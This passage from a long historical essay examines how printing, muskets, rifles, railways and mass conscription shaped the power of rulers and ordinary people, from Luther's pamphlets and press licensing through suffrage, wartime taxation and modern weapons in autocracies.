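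Luther then turned to a wider audience, publishing 65 original works in three years, many in German and about half under eight pages long. A publisher of expensive Latin books usually printed a large edition in one place and sent copies across Europe. With a pamphlet, Pettegree explains, it was easier to send one copy to the next city, where a printer could reset it and have it on sale in two days. Seizing a shipment therefore did little to stop Luther's pamphlets, and officials who wanted to stop them had to control every city with a press. By April 1521, when he appeared before the emperor at Worms, printers had produced 615 editions of his works.

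Many of these printers had been working for the Church. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig had printed the manual for the indulgence campaign that provoked Luther, as well as the first Catholic attack on him. In 1519 he sent his son to Wittenberg with good type to print for Luther. Wittenberg's printers published about eight books a year before 1517 and an average of about ninety a year over the next thirty years. Historians estimate that about ten million copies of pamphlets were printed in the Empire between 1518 and 1530. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in German also rose in Catholic cities after 1517, and that other subjects followed, so people who could not read Latin gained access to much more than Luther's writings.

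The pope excommunicated Luther in 1521 and the emperor banned his books, but enforcement depended on the hundreds of princes and cities that governed the Empire. Luther's own ruler, Frederick of Saxony, hid him in a castle. Clergy and educated townspeople read the pamphlets and passed on their ideas in sermons and conversation. Popular movements pressured city councils, which in the 1520s began passing laws that changed worship and set up public schools. In 1555, the Peace of Augsburg let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, with exceptions for some cities. Most subjects who disagreed could conform or leave.

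Political protection may have mattered as much as printing to Luther's success. A church council burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415 for criticisms similar to Luther's, and Luther's supporters often credited the press for their better luck. But even before Gutenberg, Hus's followers defeated several crusades and kept their own form of worship because Bohemian nobles and towns fought for them.

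Access to the press did not protect the German peasants from their rulers. In early 1525, rebels in Swabia drew up the Twelve Articles, which demanded an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. Printers issued about 25 editions within two months, and the demands spread across southern and central Germany. Luther published a furious pamphlet against the rebels, and the princes' armies killed tens of thousands of them. The rising was larger than earlier peasant revolts, so printing probably helped the rebels act together, but it did not help them resist cavalry and cannon.

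### Presses, competition and Protestant cities

Economists have tried to measure how much the press contributed to the spread of Protestantism. Cities with a press may also have been richer, more literate or more independent, and could have become Protestant for those reasons. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) addressed this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Early printers learned their craft there and moved outward, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz had no other effect on religion, any link between distance and Protestantism must have come from the press. Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

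Zhao doubts that distance from Mainz can support this conclusion. More than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so being far from Mainz was hardly an obstacle to printing by 1500. Researchers have used distance from Wittenberg in the same way, and Zhao repeated one such analysis, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. Being close also predicted Protestantism for 24 of them, including Rome and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs.

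Zhao also simulated an imaginary square country in which an outcome depended only on distance from one random point. Regressing that outcome on distance from a different random point gave a statistically significant result in 94% of trials. This test is severe because the outcome contains no chance variation, so even a weak correlation looks significant. But the result for Rome comes from real data and is hard to dismiss. Rubin's estimate shows that early printing and Protestantism were correlated, but the size of the causal effect remains uncertain. In Rubin's 2011 draft, the correlation was also weaker outside the Empire and at later dates. He took this as a sign that political pressure mattered more for keeping cities Protestant than for converting them.

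The evidence about competition between printers is stronger. A city council was often a printer's most important customer, and councils across Germany initially opposed the reformers, so a city's only printer could lose the council's orders by publishing Luther. Where several firms competed, usually one had the council's business and the others had to find something else to sell. Dittmar and Seabold report that the known official printers were not among the early publishers of Protestant works. In Strasbourg, by contrast, all five major firms published Protestant works, including one run by a committed Catholic. One Strasbourg printer published a successful book by Luther in 1520 and issued the pope's condemnation of him a few weeks later.

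To test this more widely, Dittmar and Seabold collected records of nearly 300,000 publications from 1454 to 1600. They did not know the religion of most authors, so they trained a statistical model on the titles of books by 459 known Protestants and Catholics. It classified 86% of these authors correctly. They found that German-speaking cities with more competition among printers before 1517 produced more Protestant works afterwards, and that cities with more Protestant works were more likely to adopt a Reformation law.

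Printers may have gathered in cities where readers already wanted change. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at cities where a master printer had died shortly before 1517. A death often broke up agreements between local firms and drew in newcomers, and its date should have nothing to do with religious opinion. These cities also published more Protestant material. The timing of deaths is a better source of chance variation than distance from Mainz. But the result does not show that people needed a local printer to hear about Luther. In Zhao's sample, pamphlets printed in several cities reached presses more than 400 km from Wittenberg only about a month later, on average, than they reached closer presses. Local competition probably mattered because it increased the number of pamphlets and made them harder for a council to stop.

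### What the princes gained

The Church declared medieval rulers' authority legitimate, and in return it kept its land, its tax exemptions and a share of political power. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) treats this exchange as a market in which the Church was the only seller. Luther's movement offered rulers legitimacy in return for less, since the reformers needed protection and were willing to let princes control church property. Rulers closed monasteries and took enormous wealth from them, particularly in Protestant territories.

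Cantoni and colleagues tracked the movement of talent and money through the careers of university graduates and the construction of major buildings in more than 2,000 German towns. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, especially in administration, while new students moved from theology to law and the arts. Builders shifted from churches to palaces and administrative buildings. Before 1517, universities and territories that later became Protestant had followed much the same trends as those that stayed Catholic.

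The increase in construction was not in schools and hospitals, as it should have been if Protestant princes had merely taken over the Church's charitable work. Military construction did not rise before 1600 either, so preparation for religious war does not explain the increase. The same pattern followed in some territories where the date of the Reformation depended on an unexpected change of ruler rather than on economic conditions. Catholic regions near a Protestant border built more like Protestant regions than Catholic regions farther away did. A Catholic prince could apparently get better terms from the Church if he had the option of leaving it.

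The clergy were probably the main losers in this bargain. A new palace is evidence that a prince had money, but not that his nobles or towns could no longer refuse him. Cappelen and Hariri's *Taking out the church, bringing in the state* addresses this more directly, using data on castles. They argue that confronting the Church was difficult, so rulers who were already strong were more likely to adopt the Reformation, and that Church property then made these rulers less dependent on society and helped some become absolute monarchs. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Dark Side of the Reformation* (2022), they report that parliaments weakened as a result.

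If strong rulers were more likely to become Protestant, a simple comparison of Protestant and Catholic states will exaggerate how much the Reformation helped rulers. The similar trends before 1517 only partly remove this problem, because a prince could already be stronger than his neighbours without yet spending more on palaces. Weaker lords could also wait for a powerful neighbour to convert first. Cantoni (2012), in *Adopting a New Religion*, argues that this made conversion less risky, since for much of the century nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate it.

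In Denmark and England, the Reformation also benefited kings and nobles. The Danish king became head of a new Lutheran church in 1536–37, and its pastors became royal officials, according to Appel and Rasmussen's *Reformation and Power State, 1523–1660*. The nobility also grew stronger in this period. In England, the Church had owned perhaps a fifth of the land, according to The American Interest's *Political Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (2017). Henry VIII seized the monasteries' share in the 1530s but soon sold much of it to nobles and gentry to pay for wars. The buyers' descendants sat in the parliaments that opposed the crown a century later.

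The new churches also depended on governments for practical reasons. The historian Wolfgang Reinhard points out that most had no organisation of their own to educate and discipline their members, so cities and princes supplied it (summarised in First Things' *Building the Confessional State*). Religious authority across Europe became more dispersed as it passed from one Church to dozens of governments, but inside a Lutheran territory the same prince now controlled the army, the courts and the pulpit.

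### Governing with print

Rulers and city councils also used the press for everyday administration. Officials had relied on town criers and handwritten copies to announce a law. A printer could supply hundreds of identical copies for officials to post around the city and keep for reference. Officials in Milan and Lyon used print more in the later sixteenth century, often because of plague or religious conflict. Under Edward VI, the English government ordered large quantities of the texts its new Protestant church required, so much of the Protestant printing in England was done on government orders. The pace of adoption varied a great deal, and officials in the Austrian countryside made little use of the press until the eighteenth century.

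Printed forms were perhaps more important. Officials who filled in the same blank form recorded the same kinds of facts, so someone in the capital could compare returns from many districts. Lamal and colleagues note that the paper and printing industries expanded in parallel with government bureaucracies. A government with more officials had more use for printing, and printing helped it direct them, much as writing had earlier helped states keep tax registers.

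Governments also printed to persuade. Some seventeenth-century German newspapers existed only because a local ruler approved and funded them. The papacy used the press energetically under Julius II, several years before Luther did. Margaret Meserve, who studied these papal publications, thinks they had little effect because they merely restated the pope's supremacy. In the Dutch province of Groningen, the city and the surrounding rural districts printed ordinances and resolutions against each other for decades, so official print did not always represent a single authority.

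Printers usually welcomed this business and often asked for regulation. The first firm to publish a book paid for editing and typesetting, while a rival could copy the finished text. To prevent this, printers petitioned rulers for a privilege, an exclusive right to print a particular work for a period of years. A privilege protected the printer from competitors and gave the ruler leverage, because the printer could lose it. After the Council of Trent revised the Catholic liturgy in the sixteenth century, for example, printers competed for lucrative monopolies on the new service books.

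Printers' associations worked in a similar way. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, describes how German city councils and people in the trade used them to limit membership and control competition. Venice had an association of printers and booksellers from 1567, and its government made membership compulsory in 1653. In England, Mary I gave the Stationers' Company of London a charter in 1557. Its members received a near-monopoly on printing and the right to search for illegal presses, so the company policed the book trade for the crown at little expense to the crown.

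Such arrangements restricted access to printing long after the technology had spread. In 1686 France limited Paris to 36 printing firms, although many more people knew how to print and could have afforded a press. If Dittmar and Seabold are right about competition, licensing a small group of firms gave the government much of the control it would have had by owning the presses. But no government could supervise its neighbours' printers, and in politically divided parts of Europe the next jurisdiction was often a day's journey away.

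### Print against rulers

The Dutch made good use of these divisions. During their revolt against Philip II of Spain, rebels published pamphlets and prints for readers at home and abroad. In 1581, their leader William of Orange had his *Apology* printed in several languages and sent to the courts of Europe to justify rejecting the king. This helped the rebels present a tax revolt and religious war as the lawful defence of old rights. The provinces that paid for the war also protected the printers. In the republic they founded, a printer expelled from one city could often set up in another. But Lamal and colleagues think historians have exaggerated the freedom of Dutch debate, since many pamphlet wars were fights between rival authorities and stopped when they settled.

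In 1641, as England's Parliament and Charles I moved towards civil war, Parliament abolished the royal court that punished illegal printing. Over the next two decades, a London bookseller, George Thomason, collected some 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and books. Ordinary people published on politics and religion in unprecedented numbers. One group, the Levellers, printed petitions demanding religious toleration and votes for most men, and gathered thousands of signatures. Jason Peacey found in the archives that politicians and their dependants also wrote or sponsored a considerable share of the pamphlets.

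In 1643 Parliament brought back licensing, which required approval before publication. The Levellers had many supporters in the parliamentary army, but in 1649 the new government jailed their leaders and Cromwell crushed a mutiny by soldiers who sympathised with them. The press allowed people outside the elite to organise and state their demands, but the demands failed when the generals rejected them.

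The Licensing Act of 1662 confined English printing to London, York and the two universities, and Parliament had to renew it periodically. In 1695, the House of Commons let it lapse. Its stated objections were mostly practical, such as the monopoly of the Stationers' Company, delays to imported books and intrusive searches. Printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, and the first successful daily newspaper appeared in London in 1702. The government could still prosecute authors for seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers, which kept their price up.

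Parliament had already taken control of public money after 1688, so the freer press was partly a result of dispersed power, but it also dispersed power a little further. Parliament barred newspapers from reporting its debates, and in 1771 the Commons tried to arrest printers who did. City of London magistrates, including the Lord Mayor, released the printers, and the Commons sent him to the Tower. Crowds came out in his support, and the Commons stopped enforcing the ban. Voters could then find out what their representatives had said. Here, too, the printers needed another authority willing to defend them, and the voters who benefited were a small minority of the population.

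The French monarchy kept its licensing system, and smugglers supplied the books its censors refused. In *The Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France* (1995), Robert Darnton used a Swiss publisher's archive to identify 720 illegal titles in circulation. They included philosophy, pornography and scandalous stories about the royal court, and Darnton argued that together they made people lose respect for the monarchy. Access to these books was broad despite the law, although officials sometimes enforced it leniently. In 1752 the director of the book trade hid the manuscripts of the *Encyclopédie* from a search he had ordered.

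It is much harder to show that the books caused the Revolution. Roger Chartier objected that people can enjoy a scandalous book without believing it, and that many who later defended the monarchy had read the same works. Simon Burrows found that the most notorious pamphlets about Marie Antoinette hardly circulated before 1789, because the government had bought up or confiscated them. The crisis began with a debt the crown couldn't pay. Once the king had called a national assembly and censorship broke down, pamphlets did help a movement form around demands for equal representation. But the press was free only briefly, and in January 1800, a few weeks after taking power, Napoleon closed 60 of the 73 political newspapers in Paris.

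### China and the examinations

China had been printing for centuries before Gutenberg, and in some ways access to printing was broader there than in Europe. Most Chinese printers carved each page on a block of wood, so they needed no metal type or heavy press. They could print a few dozen copies, store the blocks and print more as needed. Carvers used simple tools and could travel to their customers. If cheap access to printing were enough to weaken rulers, it should have done so first in China.

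In China, printing supported the examinations through which the emperor chose his officials. The examinations were older than widespread printing, but the Song dynasty, which came to power in 960, greatly expanded them. Government presses had already published the Confucian classics, and cheaper copies allowed many more families to prepare their sons. John Chaffee estimates that the number of candidates at the first stage rose from perhaps 30,000 in the early eleventh century to 400,000 in the thirteenth. Only a few hundred at a time earned the highest degree.

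This widened access to office while strengthening the emperor against the old aristocracy. Great families had once treated high posts almost as an inheritance. Later officials had to study texts that the government chose, and they were easier to dismiss because they had no independent claim to their posts. Local gentry still had considerable influence, but they too wanted degrees for their sons.

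Commercial publishing weakened official control in China in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Publishers sold large numbers of novels, almanacs and guides to the civil service examinations. Kai-wing Chow argued in *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China* (2004) that the critics who wrote these guides began to rival officials as judges of what the classics meant. They could influence what a successful essay looked like, but candidates were still competing for posts in the emperor's service. In the 1770s and 1780s, the Qianlong emperor ordered a search for books hostile to his dynasty, and officials destroyed more than 2,000 works. A Chinese publisher in trouble had nowhere like Saxony or another Dutch city to move to, which probably helps explain why a similar technology had such different political effects in China and Europe.

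### Did Ottoman sultans ban print?

Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), found no good evidence for two decrees against printing that many histories report. In these histories, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. The story fits well with the theory that Ottoman rulers resisted the press to protect the religious authorities who gave them legitimacy, but Schwartz traced it to European writers who repeated one another.

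Jewish refugees from Spain opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenians and Greeks later printed there too. In 1588, Sultan Murad III confirmed the right of European merchants to sell printed books in Arabic. Yet no Muslim in the Ottoman Empire is known to have run a press for books in Ottoman Turkish until İbrahim Müteferrika obtained the sultan's permission in 1727. The permission did not cover religious works, which were the books most in demand.

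If there was no ban, the long delay needs another explanation. Arabic script has many joined letters, so a printer had to invest in a large set of type. Readers valued handwriting, and thousands of copyists already supplied them with manuscripts. Political explanations are still possible. A printer who expected trouble from scholars or copyists might never have asked for permission, and his decision would have left no record. The limits on what Müteferrika could print suggest that religious authority mattered.

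The history of his press suggests that demand mattered as well. Müteferrika published only 17 titles, mostly on history, geography and language, in editions of about 500 to 1,000. Orlin Sabev calculated from the inventory of his estate that Müteferrika had sold roughly two-thirds of the copies before he died in the 1740s. That was a respectable result for a new business, but few people were quick to imitate him. The press then stood almost idle until the 1780s, although the sultans had renewed the permission to use it.

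## Muskets, rifles and mass armies, 1775 to 1945

The years between 1775 and 1945 offer the best evidence that widely available weapons give ordinary people more political power. Muskets and later rifles were cheap, and most men could learn to use them. Over the same period, the vote spread from small minorities to most adults in North America and much of Europe. The weapons could have helped spread the vote in two ways. Citizens who own weapons may be able to resist an oppressive government. Or a government that needs millions of soldiers may have to offer them something in return, even if it owns every rifle they carry. The evidence is much stronger for this second mechanism, bargaining.

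### The American Revolution

On 19 April 1775, about 700 British soldiers marched from Boston to Concord to destroy military stores. Thousands of militiamen, local men who trained part-time and mostly brought their own muskets, attacked them on the way back. The British lost 273 killed, wounded or missing, and the militia then besieged them in Boston. The colonies had no standing army, so the rebellion could hardly have begun without privately owned weapons.

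The colonies had many guns but little gunpowder. That April, Massachusetts counted 21,549 firearms and about 17,400 pounds of powder, less than a pound for each gun. In August George Washington, who commanded the new Continental Army, learned that he had about nine rounds per man. Orlando Stephenson calculated in 1925 that more than 90% of the powder Americans had in the first two and a half years of the war was imported or made with imported saltpetre.

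Much of the help came from France, an absolute monarchy that provided the complements the colonists' muskets lacked. It began secretly supplying the rebels in 1776 to weaken Britain. French muskets and powder helped the Americans capture a British army at Saratoga in October 1777, and France joined the war openly the next year. At Yorktown in 1781, nearly as many French soldiers as Americans took part in the siege, and a French fleet stopped the British from escaping by sea.

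Washington told Congress in 1776 that depending on the militia was "resting upon a broken staff". Militiamen went home when their short terms ended, and at Camden in 1780 most of them ran without firing. They did better alongside trained soldiers. At Cowpens the following year, Daniel Morgan asked his militia for only two volleys before they withdrew behind his Continentals, who then routed the British. This result is close to what Adam Smith expected, since by then the Continentals had become a standing army.

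The historian John Shy argued in *A People Numerous and Armed* (1976) that the militia mattered most between battles. British troops could take almost any town, but when they left, the local militia took control again, punished people who had helped the British and pressed neutral neighbours to choose a side. In March 1776 Congress asked the colonies to disarm anyone openly hostile to the rebellion. The militias resisting British rule also enforced the revolutionary government's orders and decided which of their neighbours could keep a gun.

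### Who was armed in the United States

*Guns, Democracy, and the Insurrectionist Idea* (Horwitz and Anderson, 2009) is named for the belief that private guns protect citizens from their own government. Americans tested that belief soon after independence. In January 1787, indebted farmers in Massachusetts, many of them veterans, tried to seize the federal arsenal at Springfield. State militia fired cannon at them and killed four, and an army paid for by Boston merchants dispersed the rest. Voters removed the governor a few months later, and the new legislature eased taxes and debts. The revolt also persuaded many politicians that the country needed a stronger central government. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rose against a tax on whiskey in 1794, Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen, and the rebels went home.

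Access to guns was broad among white men only. The Militia Act of 1792 required them to enrol in the militia and supply their own muskets. Southern states generally barred enslaved people from having guns without permission, and used militias and patrols to control them. In 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia, which the militia crushed within about two days. Virginia then banned free Black people from keeping guns too. By 1860 the South had nearly 4 million enslaved people, and widespread gun ownership among their white neighbours helped keep them enslaved.

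The Civil War briefly changed who was armed. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, and Abraham Lincoln said in his last public speech that he would prefer to give the vote to Black men who had been soldiers and to the most educated. After the war, Mississippi made it a crime for a Black civilian to keep a gun without a licence. Congress overruled the new southern governments in 1867, and Black men voted and won office under the protection of federal troops.

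White paramilitary groups then used private weapons against elected governments. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, Black men with shotguns and some rifles defended the courthouse for officials they considered the lawful winners of an election. The attackers, who had a small cannon, killed at least 60 people, many after they had surrendered. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898, local merchants refused to sell guns to Black customers while white businessmen bought a rapid-fire gun. Armed white men killed at least fourteen people and forced out the city's biracial government.

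These are among the clearest American cases of armed citizens successfully resisting a government, and power became more concentrated as a result. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after a new state constitution excluded most of them. Guns still helped some Black Southerners. The journalist Ida B. Wells wrote in 1892 that armed Black men had prevented lynchings in Jacksonville and Paducah, and recommended a rifle for every Black home. But Black citizens could not secure the vote with their own weapons after the federal government stopped using troops to protect their elections.

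### Two theories of the citizen-soldier

The American historian Carroll Quigley developed the idea that people's ability to refuse an order depends on the weapons available. He called a weapon "amateur" if it was cheap and almost anyone could use it after brief training, and "specialist" if it was expensive and took years to master. *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* quotes his argument that a minority with specialist weapons can usually make the majority obey. In his account, amateur weapons produce mass armies of citizen-soldiers, as in Athens under Pericles and the West in the nineteenth century, and a government then has trouble ruling against the majority.

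Quigley (1983) extended the argument to farmers in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*. He pointed out that peasants had fed every state in history but had almost no political influence except in the few periods when armies needed them. He attributed their rise in the nineteenth century to changes in weapons, though he thought peasants never became dominant. He added that force depends on organisation, morale, communications and transport as well as weapons.

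The musket does not fit neatly into Quigley's scheme, which places musketeers paid by kings in an age of monarchy that ended around 1800 and citizen-soldiers in the age of democracy that followed. A French soldier of 1800 carried much the same flintlock as his grandfather. If politics changed while the musket stayed the same, the cause must lie in how governments recruited and supplied their soldiers.

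In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the Polish-British sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in the military, and put it at the centre of his theory. He argued that inequality tends to fall as this ratio rises, a more general version of Aristotle's claim about rowers and horsemen. He also considered how easily the armed forces can suppress everyone else, since weapons that make suppression easy can cancel the leverage people gain from a high participation ratio.

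According to the post *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), however, he also thought that growing armed forces make a society more hierarchical, with everyone subordinate to a single authority, and that wars extend state control over the economy. He expected the advantage of organised forces over unarmed populations to increase. On his theory, then, a mass army can reduce the gap between rich and poor while making the state much stronger than both.

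### Railways and the size of armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that railways mattered more than politics in the rise of mass armies. The usual explanation starts in August 1793, when France's revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, which obliged the whole nation to help defend the country. Other states supposedly had to follow. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield without railways, but a large army also needed food and ammunition carried to it. Before railways, most armies lived off the land they marched through. Napoleon's had to keep moving because it soon ate everything nearby, and an army of millions would have starved.

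To test this, they collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year. The average army grew from 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 482,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. But the average share of the population in the army stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% for the first three centuries, then roughly doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth.

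Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found no significant change in army size after 1789. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies were larger by about 2 million men and by 2.1% of the population. Each additional 1,000 km of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy.

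States that expected to fight might have built more railways, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size. But the study cites evidence that such governments tended to nationalise their railways and then built less new track than governments that kept them private. A bigger weakness is that much of the pattern comes from a few years. The results hold without the First World War but change considerably without both world wars. Nationalism also seems to have mattered in combination with railways, since literacy, the study's rough measure of it, had a positive effect on army size only where the rail network was large.

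From 1970, around when cruise missiles became effective, the great powers' wartime armies shrank by the equivalent of about 2% of the population, roughly to their level before 1859. Governments could now destroy distant targets without sending many men. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about this period, because the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and many other weapons arrived at about the same time. If citizens gained influence when governments needed them as soldiers, they should have lost some of it as armies shrank.

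### Did soldiers get the vote?

Most early conscription laws let rich men pay someone to take their place. Onorato and colleagues call conscription universal when a state removes this option and stops exempting property owners. Their dates for universal conscription can be compared with the years when all or nearly all men gained the vote.

| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
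|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867–71, national parliament only |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1793–94, then 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | 1870 in law, 1965 in the South |

Prussia, Austria, Japan and Russia conscripted men for between 39 and 58 years before letting them vote. In France and the United States, most men could vote long before universal conscription became permanent. The two reforms came close together only in Italy and Britain, so making men legally liable for service does not seem to be enough to win them the vote. In peacetime, many states drafted only some of the eligible men and could easily do without any particular group.

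Britain in 1918 is the best example of a bargain that exchanged the vote for military service. About 60% of men had been able to vote before the war, and many soldiers would have lost that right because they no longer met the residence requirement. Parliament could not easily hold an election without them. The new law gave the vote to men from the age of 21, to servicemen from 19 and to most women over 30, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million.

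Other countries explicitly linked the vote to military service. Italy's law of 1912 let illiterate men vote from the age of 30, or from 21 if they had done military service. Swedish reformers demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote" after the country introduced universal conscription in 1901, and most men had the vote by 1909, without any war. In 1917, Canada gave the vote to female relatives of soldiers and took it from many citizens born in enemy countries. Its government expected the soldiers' relatives to support conscription, which suggests that the law was partly an attempt to win the next election.

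Political rights may also have helped states raise larger armies. Onorato and colleagues found that, other things being equal, democracies at war mobilised about 1.3% more of their population than other great powers did. Men who can vote may be more willing to serve, or elected governments may find it easier to draft them.

Yagil Levy, who studies relations between armies and societies, uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to exchange military service for rights. Some groups can do this and others cannot, and he lists the participation ratio as one of five conditions that affect it. Black Americans converted their service in the Civil War into a right to vote, then lost that right once the federal government stopped enforcing it. About 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, and southern states still excluded them from elections. India sent more than a million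 men to the same war, but in 1919 Britain gave only a small minority of Indians the vote in provincial elections.

### Taxes on the rich

Tax rates are another test of whether mass warfare gave ordinary people more influence over the rich. In the Stanford News interview *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve says no country taxed even the highest incomes at more than 10% before 1914. Several countries that mobilised for the First World War then raised their top rates above 70%.

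*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) explains this by ideas of fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives, voters thought it should also tax people who had stayed at home or profited from the war. EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, reports that they found little evidence that the spread of the vote alone raised these taxes. However, governments also had enormous debts, and the rich had the money to help repay them.

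Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tried to separate the effect of fairness from that of debt. All of Britain shared the war debt, but some places lost many more soldiers than others. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to 509 constituencies in England and Wales, then compared local deaths with election results between 1918 and 1935. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who had died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote. In 424 parliamentary votes on tax, MPs for constituencies with more deaths were more likely to support progressive taxes, and this effect was strongest among Conservatives.

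The effect on elections was modest. In his simulations, raising the death rate by three points would have given the left 91 more seats over seven general elections, or about 13 per election. He acknowledges that debt could also have mattered. He also cites research on Germany that found more support for the extreme right where local losses were greater. Bereaved communities apparently wanted compensation or revenge, and other circumstances determined which party benefited.

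*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) compares up to 18 countries and finds that mass warfare raised taxes only when elites lacked the economic resources to block the increase. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* covers 20 rich economies and finds much smaller increases where war had destroyed a lot of capital, since governments there wanted investors to rebuild. Even so, the high tax rates in Britain and the United States show that majorities could impose a very large cost on a powerful minority. Those rates also gave governments far more revenue, and therefore more power over everyone.

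### Mass armies under autocrats

Napoleon drafted more than 2.4 million Frenchmen between 1800 and 1813. He held plebiscites in which nearly all men could vote, but his officials falsified the first result and no vote could have removed him. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) uses records from French archives to study how men resisted the draft. Some faked illnesses, and others paid widows to marry them because married men were exempt. More than 200,000 conscripts never reported for duty, many of them in mountainous areas where the police could not find them.

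The government responded, especially after a reform in 1808–09, by setting lower quotas for districts with rough terrain, where more men dodged the draft. Rouanet and Piano estimate that without the reform, France would have had 27% more draft dodgers in 1810. Peasants in the mountains had forced a concession of sorts, but it exempted men from service without giving them political rights. Napoleon's need for more soldiers also led him to build a stronger state, which centralised the draft, punished the families and villages of men who hid, and used the army to hunt for them.

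Imperial Germany shows how a monarchy could limit the influence of its conscripts. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament, but the chancellor answered to the emperor. In state elections in Prussia, the largest state, the votes of men who paid more tax counted for much more. The army preferred recruits from the countryside because it distrusted socialist workers. Before 1914 it trained only a little over half of the eligible men, while France trained about four-fifths. In 1913 the war minister opposed forming three more army corps, partly because they would need officers from outside the traditional classes, whom he considered less reliable.

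The First World War took that choice away, and Germany mobilised about 13 million men. In 1917 the emperor promised a fairer franchise in Prussia but delayed it. In November 1918, sailors ordered on a hopeless final attack mutinied, soldiers across the country joined them, and the monarchy fell within days. The new republic gave the vote to all men and women over 20. Andreski's mechanism did work in Germany, but only after defeat had destroyed the officers' authority.

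Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and mobilised about 15 million men for the First World War. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd shot at demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, which brought down the tsar. A few days later, the Petrograd soviet, a council of workers and soldiers, ordered the troops to put their weapons under the control of elected committees and not to hand them to officers. For several months, ordinary soldiers had both access to the country's weapons and control over them.

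They could not keep that control. The Bolsheviks seized power in the autumn of 1917 with the help of armed workers and soldiers. They won only about a quarter of the vote in the national election that followed, and closed the elected assembly after one day. They abolished the soldiers' committees and conscripted an army of about 5 million by 1920, with party officials called commissars watching the officers. Peasants around Tambov, many of them deserters with army rifles, rebelled in 1920, and the sailors of Kronstadt demanded free elections in 1921. The Red Army crushed both revolts. They still won an economic concession, because the government stopped seizing grain and charged a tax instead, but the party kept all political power.

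The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people during the Second World War, one of the highest participation ratios of any great power, yet veterans gained no way to remove their rulers. The party controlled promotions and had its own armed police, so soldiers could not easily organise against it. High participation remained compatible with autocracy after the war. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared full-time soldiers per 1,000 people in Marxist and other countries and attributed the size of a country's forces mainly to the structure of its regime.

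The difference between Britain in 1918 and the Soviet Union in 1945 came mostly from the institutions each had before the war it fought. Britain had elections, legal unions and competing parties, so soldiers and their families had a way to turn their importance to the war effort into votes. The Soviet government had already destroyed any organisation that could have bargained on the soldiers' behalf.

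### Modern weapons and revolt

Parisians in 1871 were better armed than most rebels. A war with Prussia had left the city's National Guard, a citizen militia, with modern rifles and several hundred cannon. When the government tried to seize the cannon, its soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, and the city elected its own government, the Commune. Two months later, the government had assembled more reliable troops, who retook Paris in a week and killed thousands of people. Katharine Chorley generalised from such cases in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), arguing that no revolt can defeat a modern army that stays loyal and uses its full strength.

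Weapons then improved in ways that helped armies more than rebels. A flintlock fired two or three times a minute and was accurate to about 75 metres. The Prussian breech-loading rifle, which loaded from the rear, fired three to five times faster than other rifles of its day, and a soldier could reload it lying down. Machine guns, tanks and aircraft followed. Rifles stayed cheap. An assault rifle costs the American government only about 2.5 times what a flintlock did, according to Scientia, a science magazine. But rebels with rifles now faced weapons they could neither buy nor operate.

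In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested whether such weapons protect autocrats. They recorded when every independent country adopted each of 29 types of weapon, from muskets to combat helicopters, and compared this with changes of regime between 1820 and 2010. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), the yearly chance of becoming a democracy was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed. If the yearly chances were 1% and 2.3%, about a quarter of the best-armed autocracies and half of the worst-armed would become democracies within 30 years.

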